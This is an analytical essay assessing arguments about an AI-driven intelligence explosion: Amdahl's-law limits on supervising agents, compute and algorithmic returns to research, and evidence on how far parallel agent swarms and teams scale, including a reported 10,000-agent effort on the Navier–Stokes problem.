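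Some of the friction arises because agents can optimise only narrow targets. They are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful. Lambert believes the best researchers excel at making many ideas work together, and that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers that AutoML, which was meant to automate the design of models, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. AI has since helped with many optimisation problems, including some in AI research. But METR (2026) finds these contributions hard to measure against human effort, and successes are reported more often than failures.

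People's capacity to supervise agents is another limit. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. For instance, if agents did 37.5% of an experimenter's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, output would rise to 1.6 times its previous level, and more tokens would not raise it further. Lambert adds that executives will always have to decide who gets computing power, which he considers a small source of friction.

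The natural reply is that friction falls as models improve, and Amdahl's law offers some support for this. If agents took over 75% of the work instead of 37.5%, the maximum speedup would rise from 1.6-fold to fourfold, and at 90% it would be tenfold. The fewer tasks people have left, the more it helps to automate another one. Agents seem to be taking over more of the work, judging by the rising success rates at OpenAI and the hours that Fable 5 saved in METR's pilot.

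Patel (2026) goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He thinks AIs as good as the best human researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. Such AIs could decide for themselves which experiments to run, and the limits of human supervision would no longer matter.

However, AI has so far improved much more at carrying out research than at directing it. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. The levelling-off in OpenAI's experiments fits that prediction, although a shortage of chips would have produced the same pattern. Models with better judgement would waste fewer chips on poor experiments, but they would still need chips to test their ideas.

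## Why does each further gain in AI cost more?

Each equal step in AI capability requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. Better algorithms can replace some of that computing power, but they get harder to find. Naam uses both points in the September essay, under the headings "Keeping Up the Pace Takes Exponentially More Resources" and "Ideas Get Harder to Find". The difficulty of finding ideas directly affects the strength of the feedback loop, but the need for more computing power affects it much less than it seems to.

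### Equal gains take multiplied compute

A model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the score has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude. One extra point takes about 17% more compute, and ten extra points take 4.7 times as much. The table starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 points, and assumes that algorithms never improve.

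| ECI score | Training compute (130 points = 1) | Compute added for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | – |
| 140 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 22 | 17 |
| 160 | 100 | 79 |
| 170 | 470 | 370 |

GPT-5 scores 150 at its medium setting. Matching that score with the algorithms behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken 22 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute, and another 20 points would take a further 22-fold increase.

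Labs have kept improving their models mostly by spending more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, enough for nine or ten ECI points annually. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200%. So a dollar bought about a quarter more computing power each year, and the rest of the growth in capacity came from larger budgets. If spending kept growing at that rate for ten more years, it would rise about 6,000-fold, which the world economy could not support.

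The slope of 6.5 may also be too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression of scores on compute alone would attribute to compute some of the gains from better algorithms. In the extreme case, if every model sat on a trend in which compute grew 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, the true slope would be about 3.8. Each ECI point would then have to add about 27% to research effort, instead of 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. The real bias is probably smaller, since labs also release small models with up-to-date algorithms, but correcting it would favour Naam's argument.

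Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of performance is falling rapidly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives an example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same at $0.0004 a question.

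These are prices for running an existing model, so they don't contradict the table, which concerns training a better one. But they matter for the feedback loop, because if prices for research work fell as fast as prices on benchmarks, a lab could run 13 times as many AI researchers of the same quality after a year for the same money. The benefit would depend on how much the extra copies added to the research.

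### Does "diminishing" depend on the scale?

The last column of the table makes the returns look very poor, but that pattern comes from using the ECI as the measure. Critics raised this objection in July 2026 against curves that Naam had fitted. Nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 150 on the ECI is a bigger or smaller gain in capability than the step from 150 to 170. The ECI flattens out when plotted against compute. Cunningham and colleagues use e^ECI to calculate their elasticities, and on that scale the curve for the same models keeps getting steeper, because each doubling of compute multiplies capability about 90-fold.

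Naam's 2014 calculation has the same weakness. Saying that an AI could design a successor "40% more intelligent" than itself requires a scale of intelligence with a true zero, and no such scale exists. Chalmers's series of shrinking gains also requires one, though he offered the series only to show what could happen.

The strength of the feedback loop doesn't have this problem, because it does not depend on the scale for capability. The two links that involve capability are

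(% change in research effort ÷ % change in capability) × (% change in capability ÷ % change in algorithmic efficiency).

Capability appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the percentage change in research effort divided by the percentage change in algorithmic efficiency. Neither requires a unit of intelligence, because efficiency can be measured in compute, and effort in people and spending.

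For example, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If each point adds 9% to research effort, the gains compound to 47%. Suppose we measure progress by time horizon instead, and those 4.5 points double the horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then adds 47% to research effort. On either scale, doubling efficiency adds 47% to research effort, whereas the loop would need 100% if the return to research were 1.

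The choice of scale still matters for some claims, as the critics say. Cunningham and colleagues note that a self-sustaining acceleration in capability, as opposed to algorithmic efficiency, also depends on whether capability responds more or less strongly to efficiency as algorithms improve. They think this extra term is close to zero when capability means e^ECI. If capability meant the ECI score itself, the term would be negative, because 4.5 points are a smaller percentage of 170 than of 130. The same algorithmic progress could therefore make capability accelerate on one scale but not on another. The loop's strength today is the same on every scale, but a forecast that assumes each further ECI point will keep adding 9% to research still depends on the choice of scale.

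This greatly weakens Naam's point about exponentially growing resources. A steady rise in the ECI requires exponential growth in compute or algorithmic efficiency, and a self-sustaining loop would provide that growth in efficiency. To show that the loop can't do this, Naam needs evidence about how much research each further improvement in algorithms takes.

### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

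The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. One of their cases is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they found that maintaining this pace takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

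Jones's model expresses this in one equation. With R for research effort, A for algorithmic efficiency, *b* for the response of discovery to research effort and *a* for the direct effect of existing algorithms,

amount added per year = R^b × A^a.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = R^b ÷ A^(1−a).

If *a* is below one, the denominator grows as algorithms improve, so the same research yields a smaller percentage gain. This is the sense in which ideas get harder to find. It can happen even if better algorithms help researchers. For example, if *a* is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in algorithms doubles the amount that a fixed research effort adds each year but halves the growth rate.

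For growth to hold steady, the top of that fraction must grow as fast as the bottom. This requires *b* times the growth of research effort to equal (1 − *a*) times the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which rearranges to

growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research effort = b ÷ (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the return to research, so the two growth rates on the left are enough to measure it.

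Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its return to research is surprisingly high. In Bloom and colleagues' data, research rose 18-fold over a little more than four decades, or about 7% a year, while transistor counts doubled every two years, or grew about 41% a year. The ratio of the two, using continuous growth rates, is about five, which is five times the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI. If AI had the same return as chips, each ECI point would need to add only about 3% to research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Naam is almost certainly right that ideas in AI get harder to find, but his argument holds only if they get harder quickly.

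### Measuring the return for AI

The inputs to research effort have no common unit, so Cunningham and colleagues average their growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. If staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, while compute accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, effort roughly triples each year, because (1/3 × ln 2.5) + (2/3 × ln 3.3) is about 1.1, which is roughly the natural logarithm of 3. These figures come from estimates the paper cites, so a tripling is a reasonable starting point.

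Growth in inference could lower the estimated return. If inference had made up 5% of spending and grown 100-fold in a year, total effort would have grown 3.6-fold. With efficiency tripling, the return would fall from 1 to 0.86. The alternative is to subtract input price inflation from the growth in total research spending, but no existing price index suits a budget in which computing rapidly gets cheaper and salaries do not.

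Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more widely. The table uses figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. "Pretraining" is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and "all stages" adds the later training that makes it useful.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return if effort triples | Return if effort grows fivefold | Gain needed per ECI point if effort triples |
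|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small runs) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest runs) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 0.68 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 7% |

Anson Ho led the work behind both the 3-fold estimate in 2024 and the 10-fold estimate in 2026. Parker Whitfill and colleagues produced the 3.5-fold estimate in 2025. The 3.5-fold and 10-fold estimates are both meant to cover every stage of training, so the choice of stages can't explain the large gap between them.

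Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually estimate how much capability the growth in compute should have produced and attribute the rest to algorithms, much as economists attribute to technology whatever growth labour and capital can't explain. Any error in estimating compute therefore causes an error in estimating algorithmic progress. Data on training compute since 2024 are poor, and if a new model used twice the compute that an analyst assumed, an apparent tenfold gain in efficiency was really fivefold.

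The remainder also includes gains from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Labs spend heavily on data for the later stages of training. If that spending explains much of the tenfold figure, it should also count as research effort, and the return would be lower than 2.1. Labs may be able to gain only once from filtering out poor text before pretraining.

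Forethought reaches a more favourable answer than Cunningham and colleagues. It finds that software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science has probably outpaced the growth in research effort, which implies a return above one. But it measures effort by the number of human researchers. If staff doubled each year while efficiency tripled, counting only people would give a return of 1.6. If compute also grew 3.3-fold each year and made up two thirds of the budget, including it would lower the return to about 1.1. Counting only people makes sense if extra chips contributed little to the discoveries, but labs' spending on experiments suggests that they don't believe this.

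Algorithms that help only large training runs complicate the estimates further. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. It might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. An analyst who compares old and new algorithms at today's scale would credit researchers with the whole fourfold gain, although most of it appeared only because labs bought more chips. A lab that automated its research but had no extra chips could not get further gains this way.

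Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time, so their figures would include little of the gain that comes from scale. This seems right for the companies' internal figures, but the public estimates in the table compare models across longer periods, so his argument doesn't apply to them. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle this.

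Even with perfect data, the simple ratio gives the correct return only if algorithmic efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. If its growth is speeding up, research effort is rising faster than steady growth requires, so the ratio understates the return. If growth is slowing down, the ratio overstates it. Cunningham and colleagues consider the smooth historical record a reasonable basis for using the ratio, but they don't expect it to hold if self-improvement changes the pace of growth.

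A return of about 1 is therefore a fair central guess, and anything from about 0.6 to 2 seems defensible. For the loop to sustain itself, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 26% at a return of 0.6, or about 8% at a return of 2. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a gain of 9% from the most generous survey of engineers, which would be enough at a return of 2 but well short at 0.6.

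### Spending per unit of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examine the cost of AI progress in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, published in November 2026. As Smith summarises it, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending. Garicano and Imas also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

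AI progress can speed up even as each further gain costs more, and it slows only when that cost rises faster than research budgets. If a lab triples its research spending each year while the cost of one unit of progress doubles, it makes one and a half times as much progress as the year before.

The rising price of each gain is weaker evidence than Garicano and Imas's conclusion about ideas, because the price depends on what counts as a unit of gain. If the unit is an equal step on an index like the ECI, the price would rise even if algorithms improved as easily as ever, because each step needs a larger multiple of compute than a fixed budget can buy. Their conclusion about ideas is more useful because it concerns the exponent *a* in Jones's equation. But even with *a* below one, the loop through AI could make up the difference, as it might if AI research had the same return as chip research.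 Their findings therefore make an explosion less likely but don't rule one out.

### Does better AI only maintain the pace?

According to Naam, Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current rate of progress. Naam suggests that AI makes the company's researchers more productive, but that most of this gain goes to offsetting the growing difficulty of the research.

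The argument is strong if the pace was steady. Staff and chips at the leading labs were growing two- to threefold a year or more. A loop at or above the threshold would have sustained a steady or faster pace by itself, and the added staff and chips would have increased it further. A steady pace despite that growth therefore implies a loop below the threshold. This argument has an advantage over the calibrations because it doesn't require an estimate of how much each ECI point adds to research.

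Anthropic's statement alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, though. If AI was key to maintaining the pace, then progress would have been slower without it, but this doesn't mean the pace stayed flat with it. A company whose progress was speeding up could truthfully say the same thing.

METR's later assessment suggests that AI did more than maintain the pace of progress. In a passage Smith quotes, METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Naam can't use a steady pace to show that the self-improvement loop is too weak. But the acceleration wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was still adding staff and chips.

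## What do more agents working in parallel add?

Naam argues in his October essay that a lab running a million copies of its existing model would gain a lot of speed but little intelligence. A lab might try this to compensate as each further gain in AI becomes more expensive. He counts the diminishing returns from parallel agents "among the strongest" he has examined.

### The two charts

Naam uses two charts to compare the gains that groups of agents made on harder problems in experiments with the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. One chart stops at 100 agents, and the other extends the curves to a billion. Each curve is measured in units of its own gain from one agent to ten. At 100 agents the experimental curves are already far below the assumed ones, and at a billion the gap is many orders of magnitude.

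This unit lets Naam put very different experiments on one chart, but it leaves out how much the first ten agents achieved. It shows only the shape of each curve beyond ten agents, and simple curves diverge enormously over that range. The table applies the unit to four textbook rules.

| Agents | Best of many separate tries | Equal gain per tenfold increase | Output grows with the square root of agents | Output grows in proportion to agents |
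|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 1 million | 3.2 | 6 | 460 | 110,000 |
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 9 | 15,000 | 110 million |

The "best of many" column assumes that agents work separately, that only the best result counts, and that scores follow a bell curve. The last two columns are power laws, the form that Jones's model uses for research effort. At 100 agents, the highest figure is about seven times the lowest, which an experiment can detect. At a billion agents, it is nearly 30 million times the lowest, almost entirely because of the choice of curve.

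The two groups of curves may also measure different things. Economic models of self-improvement count research effort, which a thousand agents can increase by working on a thousand separate, ordinary problems. Naam accepts that extra agents help with such problems, but his experimental curves show how much better a group does on hard ones. So his charts are evidence that a swarm isn't much more intelligent than its members, not that it does little research. If AI progress consists mainly of many modest improvements, a lab could achieve a lot through speed alone, as long as it had the chips to test them. Naam's charts matter much more if progress depends on ideas that no single agent would have.

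### Why repeated attempts run out

Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^N,

which is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Now suppose a harder problem, where one attempt in a million succeeds. A hundred agents then have a 0.01% chance, and it takes a million agents to reach 63%.

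As a rule of thumb, N agents can solve problems on which a single attempt has about a 1-in-N chance. If each step up in difficulty makes success ten times less likely, every tenfold increase in agents lets them solve problems one step harder, so a billion agents can solve problems nine steps harder than one agent can. Returns therefore diminish steeply even when the attempts are independent and somebody can always recognise a correct answer.

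In practice, attempts by copies of one model are not independent. Suppose the 1% success rate is an average over two kinds of problem, half of which the model solves 2% of the time and half of which it can't solve at all. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve 43% of the problems instead of 63%, and no number of attempts would solve more than 50%. Copies do tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a series of experiments on groups of agents, 18 out of 30 agents given the same coding task chose the same name for their branch, a separate version of the code in which a programmer makes changes. Agents that agree this often on an arbitrary name probably also tend to try the same ideas.

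*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this overlap. The name comes from the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as more people join. A small pilot run yields two numbers that predict how many of a group's agents contribute independent evidence. One of them, beta, indicates whether more agents will help, and a value close to zero means the group has hit a hard ceiling.

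A standard formula from survey statistics shows how low such a ceiling can be. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1 and the group averages its answers, N agents are worth

N ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (N − 1))

independent ones. A hundred agents are worth about nine, and a billion are worth ten.

Labs can raise the limit on what parallel agents can achieve by making the agents less alike. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two differing agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones across seven benchmarks. This supports Naam's complaint about identical copies, but also means that experiments with identical copies understate what a well-designed group of agents could do.

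Someone also has to recognise the correct solution among the attempts. Suppose an automatic check accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, about half of the accepted solutions are correct. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct, the check accepts about a hundred wrong solutions for every correct one, and running more agents doesn't improve that ratio. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem the verification gap. It tested ten leading agents on realistic requests involving search, coding, reasoning and tools, and found that neither longer runs nor more parallel attempts brought consistent gains.

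The gap varies a lot within AI research. An agent that rewrites code to run faster can time the new version immediately, but an agent with an idea for a better training method may need a large experiment to test it.

### Some work has to happen in order

Even the gains in speed have limits. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents on programming work whose parts depended on one another to varying degrees. The teams gained most where the parts were independent and almost nothing where each part had to wait for the one before. Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to human supervision, set a clear upper bound on their speedup. Under that law, if 95% of a job can be divided up, 100 agents finish it about 17 times faster than one would, and a billion agents only 20 times faster.

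*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) applies the same idea to AI research. Chai simulates a search as a network of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. Chai based the simulation's structure on two real searches by AI agents, one for a better way to train language models and one for a better way to train image generators. The language-model search had about 723 steps in 17 layers. The best training method was 94% of the way down, so it was the product of about fifteen improvements, each building on an earlier one.

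However many agents work in parallel, none can begin the fifteenth improvement until the fourteenth has been found. Chai's simulation also assumes that the deepest steps take ten times as long as the first. On those figures, the whole search contains roughly thirty times as much work as the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, so even an unlimited number of agents could finish it only about thirty times faster than one agent. That would still be a big gain for a lab that now waits months for results, but adding more agents would stop helping long before there were a million of them.

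The network records the path that agents took, but a larger swarm might find a shorter one. Human researchers sometimes skip a long series of small improvements by trying something very different. It is unclear whether swarms can do this, and Naam leaves open a similar question about conceptual breakthroughs.

### What happens when agents cooperate

Agents that exchange results can do things that separate attempts can't, but they can also mislead one another. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance first rises with the number of agents and then falls, as repetition and conflicting arguments outweigh the benefit of extra views. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents. On reasoning problems, going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 27%. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may work better in groups.

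One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that agents running at least one model can pool what they know. It used a classic test from group psychology called the hidden profile. Four agents discussed a decision in which the evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. But groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and Azhar and Warren don't know why.

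The low scores show that a group can do worse than one well-informed member. They are weaker evidence about swarms in a lab, because the experimenters divided up the facts on purpose, and a lab could give every agent access to everything. But 10,000 agents produce far more text than any one of them can read. The gap between Mythos 5 and the others also suggests that today's coordination failures may not be permanent.

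Another of Anthropic's experiments had a more encouraging result, described in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the study. Forty-five agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and could check one another's findings, while a separate agent judged which flaws were new and real. With Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens. Agents that searched independently found 21 using about 6.5 million.

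The group found nearly 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens, but this overstates its efficiency because about half of those flaws were in parts of the code that the independent agents weren't asked to search. In the parts that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage was that its agents decided for themselves where to look, built tools and began to specialise. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger effort missed. Anthropic expects specialisation to overtake uncoordinated searching as models improve.

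Most of this supports Naam. Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, and the group mainly searched more widely. Its results provide little evidence about whether the agents together could find a flaw too subtle for any of them to find alone.

### Small teams beat crowds

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in November, after Naam's essay, reports an experiment that comes closer to answering that. The researchers set twelve long, automatically scored tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and breaking into a web browser. Each agent ran for 12 hours on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. The researchers compared three ways to use 100 agents: all working alone, all in one team with a shared forum, or in ten separate teams of ten. They scored each arrangement by the best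 result that any of its agents produced.

Adding more agents that worked alone soon brought diminishing returns. Fifty agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved. But expanding a team from 64 agents to 100 lowered its score on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents working alone.

Ten teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30%. They also beat 100 solitary agents on ten of the twelve tasks, with an average advantage of 27% across all twelve. Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best of N independent tries,

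expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N),

where μ is the average score of one try and σ measures how much scores vary. More tries add less and less, because the square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. A single big team is only one try, so it gets nothing from the second term. Small teams raise the average and still leave room for several tries.

The formula is rough. It correctly predicted whether teams would beat solitary agents on nine of the twelve tasks, and it failed mostly where scores were far from a bell curve. But it explains why arguments about swarms so often go wrong, because "a hundred agents" can mean a hundred separate tries, one large collaboration or something in between, and the results differ.

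The experiment also undermines Naam's division between speed and intelligence. On a machine-learning task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, the best of ten solitary agents scored 69.1 on average, while a team of ten scored 79.0. Both used ten agents for 12 hours, so the extra ten points came from what the agents shared. A single agent's average rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12, whereas two agents working together for six hours gained about five points with the same total agent time as one agent working for 12. If extra agents provided only speed, one agent with enough time would catch up with a team, and on this task it showed little sign of doing so.

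The gain was largest on the proof task, which asked agents to formalise Carleson's theorem, a hard result in analysis. One agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100, a team of ten averaged 23.2, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. In Naam's unit, that puts 100 agents at 2.6, so the second tenfold increase added more points than the first. This was the most favourable of the twelve tasks, and a point near the top of its scale may be harder or easier to gain than one near the bottom. Still, the result contradicts the idea that gains on harder problems must shrink quickly from the start.

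Other results in the paper fit Naam's argument better. Teams did worse when one agent assigned the work, so copying the structure of a human organisation isn't an easy fix. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were easy for the model, though they still clearly helped on hard ones. Once a lab has found the best team size, the gains from adding more teams follow the same slow-growing square root.

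More agents could partly make up for a weaker model, however. Teams of agents running the small model beat five agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, on four of eight tasks for the same price. A lab would gain only so much from this, because the best small-model team could be picked out only on tasks with an automatic score.

### The swarm that solved Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem appears to directly refute Naam's argument. The problem, which had been open for about 90 years, asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents working together proved that it can, roughly 88 hours after the effort began.

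OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. After a while, it used Codex, its coding agent, to summarize the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received one of these summaries. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

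If 10,000 agents shared that work evenly, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. They evidently did most of their work separately. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, they would have put in about a century of agent time, so at the very least the swarm made the work much faster.

It is harder to tell how much the extra agents added beyond speed, because several other things changed at the same time. The agents ran on a new internal model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company switched to a further-trained version during the run. Before that, a group of nearly 100 agents running on the new model, a hundredth of the size of the larger group, had solved a famous and closely related problem in about 50 hours. That problem concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. People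 at OpenAI then gave the result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents over from other problems.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The pair had shown how to build a breakdown in the fluid's motion out of infinitely many layers, using an external force. The remaining step was to make that force smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using a variety of AI models, had a computer-checked proof of a similar result for the Euler equations by 22 August, before OpenAI's effort began.

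This history makes it less likely that only a huge swarm could have found the proof, but doesn't rule that out, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the prize problem itself. OpenAI's account includes no run in which the same model worked on Navier–Stokes with 100 or 1,000 agents, which would help separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the model's quality. So the result fits two views equally well: Naam's view that swarms mostly bring speed, and the view that the last step needed thousands of agents to search widely and share what they found.

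The result does rule out a stronger claim than Naam's, that swarms can't contribute to major discoveries at all. Cost was no great obstacle either. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. A lab that could buy comparable advances in AI research for that sum would do so repeatedly. But most ideas about how to train a better model lack the reliable check that a proof has.

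### From a hundred agents to a billion

Controlled experiments have covered about two tenfold increases, from one agent to 100. Naam's second chart adds seven more, to a billion agents. Extrapolating that far can produce impossible results. On a node-classification task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8. Wang and colleagues' formula then gives a score of about 124 for the best of a billion agents, although the test's maximum is 100.

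A capped test must flatten eventually, however much the agents still have to give. Ten agents that score 90 out of 100 leave only ten points for the next billion to gain. Some published curves level off for an even simpler reason. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, provides a formula that predicts performance from the number of agents and the time they have:

P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), with g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1).

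Here N is the number of agents, t is time, and α, β and γ are constants that the researchers fit to their data (this γ is unrelated to the one in the spending formula). The researchers chose the formula so that performance would approach 100 and gains would diminish. A good fit shows that these assumptions suit the range they tested, but not that they hold for a billion agents, because every curve of this form levels off.

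The optimistic curves have no better support at that scale. A power law that describes a few thousand human researchers is weak evidence about a billion near-identical copies, and the experiments give good reason to expect fewer useful ideas from copies than from people with different training and interests. Better technology could also raise the limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel, as it can in Phil Trammell's model, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains.

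No one could run a billion such agents soon, either. If each wrote as many tokens as the average agent in the Navier–Stokes effort, under four days of work would cost about $650 billion at Willison's price. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman found on benchmarks, the same work would cost about $4 billion two years later. A million agents would cost $650 million today, which the largest labs could already afford for an effort they thought important enough. A million, the number in the title of Naam's essay, is therefore the more useful test, and is only four tenfold increases beyond the controlled experiments.

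Poor returns to extra copies favour Naam's opponents in one respect, because they make a better model more valuable relative to more copies. Under the spending formula of Cunningham and colleagues, one extra ECI point is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30% more AI researchers of the same quality. That range is too low if further copies add almost nothing on the hardest problems, since a better model that can solve those problems is then worth far more than 30% extra copies. Naam's evidence therefore counts heavily against a runaway that depends on the number of agents, but much less against the kind Good originally described, which depends on each model being better than the last.

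### Naam's test

Naam ends the essay with ways to measure improvements in how agents scale and a prediction about a natural experiment in newly released data from Anthropic. He also says what would change his mind. A fair test of his distinction must vary the number of agents while keeping the model, tools and time fixed, and must use problems that a single agent fails however often it tries. Counting the problems a swarm solves in a day would measure only the gain in speed, which he already accepts.

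Wang and colleagues' experiment meets most of these conditions for up to 100 agents, and its results are mixed. Scores fell for the largest teams, as Naam would expect. But small teams gained more on the proof task than his summary suggests, and they did so through a simple change in organisation, without a better model. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to swarms. It gave several simulated users a separate agent each and made the agents share something, such as a computing budget. In all four of its environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Agents inside a lab would have more closely aligned goals, but they too would compete for chips.

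OpenAI is in the best position to run a sharper test by repeating the Navier–Stokes effort with 100 and 1,000 agents. At Willison's price, the two runs would cost about $700,000 in total. Both would have to use the model as it was in early September and a copy of the internet from before the proof appeared, because the runs would show nothing about swarms if the agents could look up the answer.

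## Is there a limit to how many AI researchers can usefully work at once?

Controlled experiments have used at most about 100 agents, so any forecast for a million has to rely on an assumption. Most economic models assume, as Jones's equation does, that at a given level of algorithmic efficiency, the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a constant power. Economists usually call that power lambda (λ). It is the same quantity as *b*, the response of discovery to research effort.

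If lambda is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.4 times as fast, whether a lab goes from ten researchers to twenty or from a billion to two billion. A million times as many researchers make it a thousand times as fast. Modellers set lambda below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Each extra researcher adds less speed than the last, but progress keeps getting faster without limit, so enough researchers could in principle produce a century of progress in a few hours.

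### The exponents behind the forecasts

Davidson and Houlden (2025) set lambda at 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates what happens once AI has fully automated AI research. They hold the compute for experiments fixed and assume that it matters as much as thinking does, so the exponent on researchers alone is half of lambda, or 0.3. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

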